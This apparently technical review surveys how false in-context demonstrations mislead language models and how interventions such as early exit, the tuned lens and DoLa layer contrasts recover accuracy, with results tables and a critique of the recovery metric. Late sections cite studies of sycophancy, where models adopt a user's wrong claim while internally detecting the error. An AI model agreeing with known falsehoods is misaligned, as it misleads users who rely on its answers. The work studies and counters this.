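# Interventions that keep language models from adopting errors shown in context

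## How false demonstrations change a model's answers, and how recovery is measured

A large language model can often do a new task after being given a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with a label or answer. When the labels in the demonstrations are false, models tend to produce false labels of the same kind, often on inputs they would have labelled correctly without examples.

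Instead of retraining the model, one can leave its weights alone and intervene while it runs. Researchers have taken the answer from an intermediate layer, subtracted one prediction from another, switched off the components that copy labels, and pushed the network's internal state in a direction associated with true statements. Many of these tools come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

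Here is a small invented case, a sentiment task with its labels flipped:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: Two hours of boredom. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: The cast is superb. Sentiment:

The last review is positive, but a model that continues the pattern of the first two lines will write "Negative". So few demonstrations usually have a weak effect, which grows as more are added. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on sentiment tasks. One demonstration with a flipped label lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the model scored 90.4% with no demonstrations, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones.

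### What happens between prompt and answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use it as a classifier, one compares the probabilities of the label words, here "Positive" and "Negative", at the point where the label should come.

A language model computes its answer through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 48 layers and represents each token position as a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to those numbers. The running sum, called the residual stream, carries results from earlier layers to later ones. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the information already at that position. Only the attention heads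 can carry a label from an earlier demonstration to the position where the new answer will appear.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that completes repeated sequences. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it promotes "sat". The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second, called the induction head, uses that record to find the position that followed the earlier A, and promotes the token there. Olsson and colleagues also proposed a looser version in which the earlier text only has to be similar to the current text. This version matters for false demonstrations because, if a new review resembles an earlier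 one, such a head would promote the earlier review's label, whether or not that label is correct.

Researchers have not settled how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had mainly correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with another proposed mechanism, function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the demonstrations. The two mechanisms suggest different repairs. Disabling the heads that copy may be enough if the model is copying a wrong label, but the error would remain if the demonstrations have instead changed the model's representation of the task.

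Because every layer adds to the same running sum, one can stop partway and see what the model would predict from the sum so far. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ for the matrix that the model uses at the very end to turn its internal state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Then

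$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When $\ell$ is the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output; for any earlier layer it gives the prediction that would result if all later layers added nothing. The method involves no training, since it reuses the model's own output step.

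The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same form as the last one, which holds better for some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while a variant with a learned correction for each layer succeeds. So failing to read the right answer at some layer is weak evidence that the model lacks it there.

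### The 2023 test

The experiment that set the terms for this line of work comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gathered 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical entailment and topic, and ran 11 models on them. Eight were plain pretrained models, from Pythia-410M up to GPT-NeoX-20B and including GPT-J-6B and Llama2-7B, and three were instruction-tuned versions. For each model and dataset they drew 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text), and they varied only how the demonstrations were labelled:

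- correct labels;
- permuted labels, where every class consistently takes another class's label, so that in a news task all World articles might carry "Sports" and all Sports articles "Business";
- half-correct labels, a mixture of correct and permuted ones in equal numbers;
- random labels.

They scored the answers by calibrated accuracy. Models often favour one label regardless of the input, and this bias changes with the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 on two positive reviews, and 0.7 and 0.6 on two negative ones. If we take the likelier label each time, the model answers "Positive" four times and its accuracy is 50%, even though it has ranked the reviews perfectly. Calibrated accuracy compares each label's probability with the median for that label over the dataset. The median for "Positive" is 0.75, both positive reviews lie above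 it and both negative ones lie below, so the score is 100%. With $c$ classes, the threshold is the $(c-1)/c$ quantile instead of the median. The correction removes a good deal of noise, but the scores differ somewhat from what a user would see, since a user has one input and no dataset for computing a median.

False labels lowered accuracy in every condition. For GPT-J at 40 demonstrations, the accuracy gap (accuracy with correct demonstrations minus accuracy with false ones) was 0.28 with permuted labels, 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 with half-correct labels. With permuted labels, average accuracy across the datasets fell from 65.5% to 37.4% for GPT-J, from 61.7% to 45.2% for GPT-NeoX and from 54.2% to 42.0% for GPT2-XL. For most datasets, the gap widened with more demonstrations.

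These results qualify the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random labels barely hurt performance. According to that paper, demonstrations matter because they show the format, the range of inputs and the possible labels. But random labels are a milder test than permuted labels, which are all wrong in a consistent way. In a two-class task, about half of random labels are correct by chance, and the wrong ones follow no pattern.

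### Copying or confusion

When false demonstrations lower accuracy, the model may be confused and guessing, or it may be copying their errors. Halawi and colleagues distinguished the two with the permuted score, which measures how often the model gives the wrong label that the permutation assigns to the input's true class. In a four-topic news task, a model that guesses would spread its errors over three wrong labels, while one that copies would put them on one. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they divided each score by the rate expected from random choice. For GPT-J, this ratio, averaged over the multi-class datasets, rose steadily with the number of false demonstrations and had doubled by the fortieth, which shows that the model was copying. They traced part of this copying to a few attention heads in the late layers.

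With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the permuted score can't separate following the false labels from making other errors. Accuracy can be compared with chance instead, since a guessing model scores about 50% and only a model that follows the flipped labels can score far below that. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that flipping every label cut the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' accuracy hardly changed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same ordering by size in both chat-tuned and untuned models. On this evidence, greater capability doesn't protect a model, because a more capable model is also better at picking up the pattern in its prompt.

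*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models given flipped labels only partly adopt the flipped rule. Their accuracy on it rises well above chance and then levels off, and their predictions stay less certain than under normal labels. Something from pretraining still favors the normal labels, and an intervention might be able to strengthen it.

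The test is also ambiguous, because consistently permuted labels could be a user's mistake or a convention the user wants the model to adopt. Halawi and colleagues score against the original labels, so a model that learned the new convention perfectly would get zero. They argue that people do make systematic errors, as when an inexperienced programmer uses the same wrong method name throughout a file. That seems fair for their purpose, but "correct" in this literature means consistent with the ordinary meaning of the labels, whatever the user intended.

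The models tested in 2023 are all old now and their exact gaps are out of date, but the effect persists. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested commercial classifiers, which estimate how likely each of the user's possible answers is for a given text. The prompts contained labelled examples similar to the input, drawn from a pool. When Bodner gave 30% of the pool plausible wrong labels, six of these classifiers lost 12.6 points on average, and a chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, lost 11.7 on the one dataset tried. In a further experiment on a single classifier, Jev, Bodner started with prompts containing three correct examples and either deleted or mislabelled them. Jev lost 13.1 points more when the examples were mislabelled than when they were deleted. A wrong label therefore does more harm than the loss of a correct one, and this extra harm is the part an intervention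 can hope to undo.

### Measuring recovery

The usual measure of success is recovery, the share of the accuracy gap that an intervention closes. Let $C_0$ and $F_0$ be the accuracies with correct and false demonstrations before the intervention, and $C_1$ and $F_1$ the same two after it. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(C_0 - F_0) - (C_1 - F_1)}{C_0 - F_0}.$$

The top of the fraction equals $(F_1 - F_0) + (C_0 - C_1)$. The first bracket is the improvement on false prompts, which is the aim. The second is the damage to correct prompts, and it counts in the intervention's favour. Three invented interventions on the same model show the consequence:

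| | Accuracy, correct demonstrations | Accuracy, false demonstrations | Gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80% | 50% | 30 points | – |
| A | 79% | 62% | 17 points | 43% |
| B | 67% | 50% | 17 points | 43% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 50% |

A works, but B achieves the same recovery while repairing no answers and breaking 13 in every hundred that were right. C has the highest recovery even though it makes the model worse on both kinds of prompt. A recovery figure therefore means little unless both accuracies are reported with it. Halawi and colleagues report the change in accuracy on correct prompts alongside each gap reduction. Recovery is also unstable when the starting gap is small. If the gap is 2 points, a chance variation of 1 point changes recovery by 50 percentage points.

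*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studies prompts whose demonstrations all carry one label, and uses a formula that avoids the first problem. The formula takes the unmodified model's result on a control prompt as a fixed target and measures how far the intervention moves the result on the misleading prompt towards it. Liu applies this to the probability of the right label. Applied to the accuracies in the table, it gives 40% for A, 0% for B and −17% for C. However, the formula leaves out the intervention's effect on correct prompts.

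### The assumption that the answer is there

Most of these methods are based on the assumption that the model would have answered correctly without the false demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the right answer is probably present in the network and imitation overrides it, since models often do well with no examples. The evidence for this is good for some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 90.4% on SST-2 without demonstrations, so it does not need them to tell positive sentiment from negative. Liu could also read the right label from the middle layers of a smaller Llama model whose final output was wrong.

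The assumption fails on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora that asks whether two questions mean the same. Krishna Kumar found that the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correct ones and 71.6% with eight flipped ones, so the model learned something it needed even from false demonstrations. The crudest intervention, deleting the demonstrations, makes the correct and false prompts identical, so the gap is zero and recovery is 100% on any dataset. Deletion would be worthwhile on SST-2, where the model's score would rise 43 points on false prompts and fall about 2 on correct ones. On QQP, the score would fall 31 points on false prompts and 38 on correct ones, despite the same perfect recovery.

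## Reading the answer from an intermediate layer

Deleting the demonstrations removes whatever the model could have learned from them, which on QQP was a great deal. Early exit keeps them in the prompt but reads the answer from an intermediate layer, ignoring the later ones. This can help only if some intermediate layer encodes the task and the meaning of the new input before the model copies the false labels.

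The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the whole prompt, demonstrations included, through the first $\ell$ layers.
2. Take the residual stream at the last token, where the label should come next.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, as in the logit lens.
4. Compare the scores of the label words, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and choose the highest.

Reading the answer from layer $\ell$ gives the same result as running the full model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero, but takes less computation. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so only people who can run the model themselves can use it.

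Comparing label scores at an intermediate layer can mislead if the model favors one label there regardless of the input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ranks of the possible answers through the layers of Pythia-6.9B. The valid options reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. On film reviews, "positive" was on average the leading option all the way to the last layer, so reading the answer from a middle layer might give "positive" for every review. The median calibration that Halawi and colleagues use removes such a constant preference. Without calibration, GPT-J's accuracy at early layers was much noisier and on some datasets no better than guessing, though early exit still beat the full model on most datasets.

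### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy after every layer. In the early layers, demonstrations with correct and permuted labels gave nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy then diverged at about the same depth on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They call this depth the critical layer and define it as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. It is layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and falls between layers 13 and 17 in Llama2-7B. Beyond it, accuracy with false demonstrations declines, which they call overthinking, so answers read from an intermediate layer are more accurate than those read from the last one.

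Accuracy may fall so late because the heads that copy wrong labels depend on what earlier layers have computed. An attention head in layer 14, for example, reads what the first 13 layers have written at earlier positions. Suppose a prompt contains 20 positive reviews labelled "Negative" and 20 negative reviews labelled "Positive". If earlier layers haven't yet distinguished the two classes, a head spreads its attention equally over both labels and favours neither. Once those layers have computed the class of each review and stored it at the label positions, a head can match by class. For a new positive review, it then attends to the 20 "Negative" labels, and each such head in the later layers adds to the score of "Negative". With correct demonstrations, the same heads add to the score of the right label, which would explain why accuracy in that case keeps rising after the critical layer.

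This account is a hypothesis, and the layer-by-layer curves alone cannot establish it because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the logit lens gives correlational evidence. Some causal evidence supports it, since removing only the attention heads of the late layers in GPT-J helps about as much as removing those layers entirely. The explanation matters less for judging early exit as a repair, because its accuracy at layer 16 is measured on the answers it returns.

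### How much accuracy comes back

For three models, Halawi and colleagues report average accuracy over the 14 datasets with the full model and with all layers after a fixed depth set to zero. The last three rows are calculated from their numbers.

| | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after layer | 16 of 28 | 30 of 48 | 32 of 44 |
| Permuted labels, full model | 37.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
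| Permuted labels, early exit | 47.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Correct labels, full model | 65.5% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| Correct labels, early exit | 64.0% | 53.7% | 62.2% |
| Gap, full model | 28.1 points | 12.2 points | 16.5 points |
| Gap, early exit | 16.3 points | 9.1 points | 16.1 points |
| Recovery | 42% | 26% | 2% |

Early exit at layer 16 raises GPT-J's accuracy by ten points on false prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on correct ones. The model still does 16 points worse with false demonstrations than with correct ones, presumably because layer 16 is slightly past the critical layer and some copying has already happened. GPT-NeoX's recovery is so low partly because early exit also raises its accuracy on correct prompts, which widens the gap. Even counting only the gain on false prompts, early exit closes only about 5% of GPT-NeoX's gap.

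Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1 points. On false prompts, GPT-J's gain is five times that error, GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points is 1.3 times, and GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points is less than half. Based on the printed errors, only GPT-J clearly improves.

The standard errors may be too large, though. An error of 1.5 points would be expected from 1,000 right-or-wrong answers, but each average covers 14 datasets with 1,000 prompts each. An error based on all of those prompts would be closer to 0.4 points, which would make GPT2-XL's gain clear as well but leave GPT-NeoX's doubtful.

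Early exit also beat the full model when the demonstrations had random or half-correct labels. When Halawi and colleagues raised the share of false labels in GPT-J's prompts from 20% to 80%, the layer-by-layer accuracy curves moved smoothly from the all-correct case toward the all-false case. The wording of the prompt made more difference. They tried 15 prompt formats for SST-2 with false demonstrations, and GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell with depth in ten of them, did not in four, and was low in one regardless of the labels.

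### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens for models on which the logit lens works badly. In BLOOM 560M, for example, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Even readable output can be badly skewed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by 0.0068 bits.

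The tuned lens inserts a learned correction, which they call a translator, before the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$. Training runs ordinary text through the frozen model and adjusts the translator so that the prediction read at layer $\ell$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This requires no task labels. A full set of translators takes under an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs, and translators trained on a base model also work well on fine-tuned versions of it.

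Belrose and colleagues then repeated the false-demonstration test on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. For most models and tasks, some intermediate layer was more accurate than the last. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, accuracy under false demonstrations peaked at 40 to 45% in an early layer of each model and fell by the last layer to the level of guessing, which is 33% if the labels are equally common. Overthinking therefore isn't limited to models on which the logit lens works, but an early exit at the peak on SICK would still return more wrong answers than right ones.

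Another problem is that a translator learns to predict the final layer's output, which here is the error one wants to avoid. If the residual stream at layer $\ell$ already weakly encodes the false label, a good translator might amplify that signal.

*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the start token and the last prompt token at layer $\ell$ and runs them through the remaining layers. In principle this suits prompts with false demonstrations, because the later layers can no longer attend to the false labels. In the paper's comparison with the logit lens, however, the two methods' accuracy at the best layer differed by only about a point in either direction.

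### A near-perfect reading in a small Llama model

Liu tested Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on deciding whether a phrase such as "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. All eight demonstrations in the prompt had the label "cat", and the test phrases described dogs. The logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14. With a control prompt containing both labels, accuracy was again near 100% at layers 9 to 11 and then dropped to 49%.

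Liu tested only descriptions of dogs and counted an answer as right whenever "dog" was more probable than "cat", so the high score at layer 11 may not mean that exiting there would repair nearly every answer. If layers 9 to 11 of this model always make "dog" more probable, they would score 100% on this test whatever the demonstrations, and 0% on descriptions of cats.

The control result makes this a serious possibility. With correct, balanced demonstrations, there is no obvious reason for a right answer to change in the later layers, yet half of the right answers disappeared there too. A preference for "dog" that fades in the upper layers would produce such a drop. Gupta and colleagues found the same type of effect, a mid-layer preference for "positive", and a weaker one for option A in multiple-choice questions.

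Liu argues that comparing the two prompts controls for any bias of the lens, since both use the same lens and the same target word. This holds for the difference between the prompts in the upper layers, which supports the claim that the all-"cat" prompt pushes the output towards "cat". But the claim that layers 9 to 11 contain the right answer depends on the level of accuracy there, and the comparison does not correct that level for lens bias. Liu also tested the reverse case, with all-"dog" demonstrations and descriptions of cats, but only for the final output.

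When Liu used activation patching to replace attention outputs in five layers with those from the control prompt, the probability of "dog" recovered 89% of the way to its control value. This helps locate where the wrong label enters. But the replacements come from a prompt with correct demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about what the middle layers hold under misleading demonstrations.

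The model probably has the knowledge, since it scored 95% without demonstrations on a four-animal version of the task. To test whether that knowledge is readable at layers 9 to 11, someone would have to repeat the layer-by-layer run on descriptions of cats. Measuring calibrated accuracy over both classes would also work, because a layer with only a fixed preference scores 50% on it.

### Choosing the exit layer

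To find the critical layer by its definition, one needs accuracy figures for both correct and false demonstrations. A user with a few unlabelled inputs has neither. Nor is there a standard depth to fall back on. For each model, Halawi and colleagues name one exit layer and count the datasets, out of 16 including two toy tasks, on which it beats the full model under false demonstrations:

| Model | Layers | Exit after layer | Datasets improved |
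|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 16 | 15 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | 27 | 14 |

The chosen layer lies anywhere from a sixth to three quarters of the way up the model. It is layer 36 for GPT2-XL and layer 27 for GPT-NeoX, whereas the average accuracies above use layers 30 and 32, so the choice does not seem to follow a fixed rule. Some of the win counts are weak evidence. If early exit and the full model were equally good, early exit would still win 11 or more of 16 comparisons by chance about one time in ten, and more often if the layer were picked after seeing the results.

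A user who lacks labels for a task could take any labelled dataset, deliberately permute its labels, find the best exit layer there and use that layer for other tasks. This relies on the critical layer depending more on the model than on the task, as it did for almost all of Halawi and colleagues' datasets. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, likewise found that the type of task only weakly influences how early a given model's predictions settle.

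*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a study of models that give in to a user's stated opinion, identifies a critical layer without using labels. It runs each question with and without the opinion and compares the two predictions at every layer by their KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The critical layer is the one with the largest divergence. One could make the same comparison with and without demonstrations.

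However, correct demonstrations also change the predictions, so a large divergence shows where the demonstrations take effect, not whether they do harm. It also doesn't necessarily mark the best layer to stop at. In the table, the exit layer comes after the critical layer in GPT-J and before it in Pythia-6.9B.

A third approach chooses the layer separately for each input. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) take the answer from the first layer where the leading label's probability exceeds a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, they use the model's answer without the demonstrations. They tested this on eight classification tasks with permuted labels, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and versions of both further trained for early exit.

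The lower layers often produced wrong answers with high confidence, so the researchers allowed no exit before layer 16 of 32. With that restriction, exiting early beat the full model on false prompts at many confidence thresholds. On some tasks, a threshold could do this while keeping at least 95% of the benefit of correct demonstrations, but on others, gains on false prompts meant losing more of that benefit.

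Setting the threshold still requires labelled data, and Wynn and colleagues used half of each dataset for it. They define the loss on each prompt as 1 if the method errs where the model without demonstrations would have been right, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. They then choose a threshold that is guaranteed, with high probability, to keep the average loss on new prompts below a tolerance such as 0.05.

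However, the average includes both correct and false prompts. On an even mixture, a method could beat the demonstration-free model by 10 points on correct prompts, fall 20 points behind it on false ones, and still meet a tolerance of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover false prompts alone, and in their experiments the loss on those prompts sometimes exceeded the tolerance.

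### Why long answers are harder

A class label is usually a single token at a known position, chosen from a short list. In free text, a model has to choose each token from its whole vocabulary, which is much harder for a middle layer than ranking "Positive" against "Negative". Gupta and colleagues found that the top prediction at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions.

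The necessary depth also changes from token to token. Predictions of function words and punctuation stop changing in early layers. When a model completes "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New York City", "New" typically needs more layers than "York" or "City". A single exit layer shallow enough to avoid copying will be too shallow for some words, and each wrong token becomes part of the context for the next.

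Wynn and colleagues tested generated answers with the older model T5-Large and passages chosen to mislead it. They fell back on the model's answer without the passage only if no token had reached the confidence threshold at any layer. This happened on 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it happened on a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better 71% of the time. They warn that the rule may work poorly for long answers, because the model might be confident about just one or two tokens of a harmful response, which would be enough to prevent the fallback.

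### Newer models

Wei and colleagues tested how many layers a model can skip if an oracle that already has the final layer's output chooses where to stop. They allowed a loss of about five points of accuracy. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the older Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers. Among newer models, Llama3-8B could skip 0.2%, Llama4-Scout 0.3%, Qwen3-8B 0.1%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B 7.3%. In most of the newer models, the predictions resemble the final one only near the last layer.

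Early exit may still repair errors caused by false demonstrations, despite these figures. Wei and colleagues used prompts without demonstrations and looked for layers whose predictions match the final layer's, whereas the repair needs an earlier layer that is right when the final layer is wrong. But if a model's middle layers produce few usable predictions of any kind, there are fewer layers at which to exit.

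Wynn and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B with extra training for early exit and found overthinking on all eight tasks when the labels were permuted. The instructions in their prompt explained what each label meant, which contradicted the false demonstrations and made the correct answer somewhat easier to reach in the middle layers.

Most other recent layer-by-layer tests use a different kind of false context, a user's wrong claim or hint. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes a wrong hint to a board-certified physician and looks for the layer from which the hinted answer stays ahead of the correct one. That layer is 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, the hint had no measurable effect before layer 28, where the probability of the correct answer collapsed. This resembles the pattern in GPT-J, so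 reading the answer just below layer 28 might work.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a different pattern. The correct answer rises sharply after layer 16 if the user states no opinion, but if the user states a wrong one, that wrong answer rises sharply after the same layer instead. Exiting early would not recover the correct answer in the second case, because no answer is available before the rise and the wrong one is available after it. The study also finds that the opinion enters the residual stream at an earlier layer than the one where an answer becomes visible to the logit lens, so a middle layer that looks unaffected by false context may already contain it.

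Model size may matter too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) applied the logit lens to three models under pressure from a user's false claims. The mid-layer peak shrank from an excess of 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Halawi and colleagues had found no such effect, but their largest model had 20 billion parameters. Pandey also found attention heads in the 70-billion-parameter model that respond to false statements, so the model still detects the error even though reading the answer from a middle layer would gain nothing.

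*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) challenges the idea behind early exit more directly. It compares prompts that differ only in their two label words, which are arbitrary symbols, rare words, the natural names of the classes, or those names swapped. In the recent models it examines, the ordinary meaning of a label word enters the computation through the late layers, and the heads that read the demonstrations have to outweigh it. In such a model, early exit would remove some of the copying, but also the part of the network that favors the right label.

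## Contrasting the predictions of different layers

Early exit discards everything the later layers add. A layer contrast keeps the final prediction but scores each token by how much its probability changed since an earlier layer's prediction. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known method of this kind, *DoLa* (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), to reduce factual errors in answers to ordinary questions, with no false demonstrations in the prompt.

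DoLa's motivating example is the capital of Washington State. The model gives "Seattle" a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence. The probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises only in the upper layers. If models generally add facts in the upper layers, a token that becomes more probable there is more likely to be correct than one that was already probable in the middle layers. DoLa therefore scores tokens by how much their probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one.

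### The algorithm

DoLa chooses each new token in five steps:

1. Apply the logit lens at a set of candidate layers. This gives a probability distribution $q_j$ over the vocabulary for each candidate layer $j$, alongside the final layer's distribution $q_N$.
2. Measure how far each $q_j$ is from $q_N$.
3. Take the candidate layer with the largest distance and call it $M$.
4. Rule out every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
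5. Give each remaining token $x$ the score below, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

The distance in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their average $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N + q_j)$:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q_N \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q_j \,\|\, m).$$

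Chuang and colleagues choose the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, because the model may have added facts between the two. In LLaMA-7B, predictions of function words and of words copied from the question hardly changed after the middle layers, while predictions of names and dates were still changing in the last few layers.

The cut-off in step 4 is necessary because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.40, "Olympia" 0.30 and an irrelevant word 0.0001, and the early layer gives them 0.40, 0.10 and 0.00001. The ratios are 1, 3 and 10, so the irrelevant word would rank first. The cut-off is 0.04, a tenth of 0.40, which removes the irrelevant word and leaves "Olympia" ranked first.

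DoLa needs no training and runs the model only once per token. It slowed the LLaMA models by 1 to 8%. But it does need some labelled data. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation questions to choose the range that supplied the candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, the upper half worked best on short factual questions and the lower half on long passages and reasoning.

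### The TruthfulQA results

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice form has three metrics. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one, MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that outscore every false one. In the open-ended form, a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The table gives results for Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023, without and with DoLa.

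| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| Truthful (%) | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| Truthful and informative (%) | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

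MC2 and MC3 rose substantially at every model size. MC1 rose by 6.6 points for the smallest model, but its change for each of the others was smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points. MC1 is the closest of these metrics to label classification because both count only the top choice.

With DoLa, the 33B model's share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 17 points because its answers were more often informative. The model answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, 38% of the time without DoLa and 8% of the time with it. The share of truthful answers fell by 6 points.

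DoLa's gains were smaller on other benchmarks. It added 1 to 4 points on FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options, and a similar amount on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. DoLa hurt the much smaller GPT2-Medium, whose accuracy on the news part of FACTOR fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way.

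### Does the contrast explain the gains?

Half of LLaMA-7B's gain in MC2 comes from a detail of the scoring. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for the multiple-choice questions because the scores were better without it. With the softmax included, as in their own definition of the method, MC2 was 52.2 instead of 63.8. MC1 hardly changed, at 31.9 instead of 32.2.

Another control weakens the explanation that DoLa removes a plausible but less factual early answer. It contrasted the final layer with layer 0, the word embeddings, where the state at the last position represents only the last token and not the question. This still raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA scores to 61.7 on MC2 and 31.6 on MC1, nearly as high as full DoLa, so most of the gain on that benchmark does not require an early layer that has begun to answer. The choice of layer mattered more on FACTOR, where picking a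 random layer for each token made the three larger models worse than ordinary decoding.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) kept DoLa's score but tested three ways to select the layer by its attention pattern: the one that differs most from the final layer's, the most spread out, or the most concentrated. On LLaMA-7B, selecting the most concentrated pattern raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8 but lowered MC1 from 34.6 to 33.4. Plain DoLa kept the best MC1 on LLaMA-33B, LLaMA-65B and Mistral-7B, and on Mistral-7B none of the alternatives differed from it by more than 0.2 points on any metric. Results on FACTOR were also about equal. Better layer selection therefore mainly improves the metrics that were already improving.

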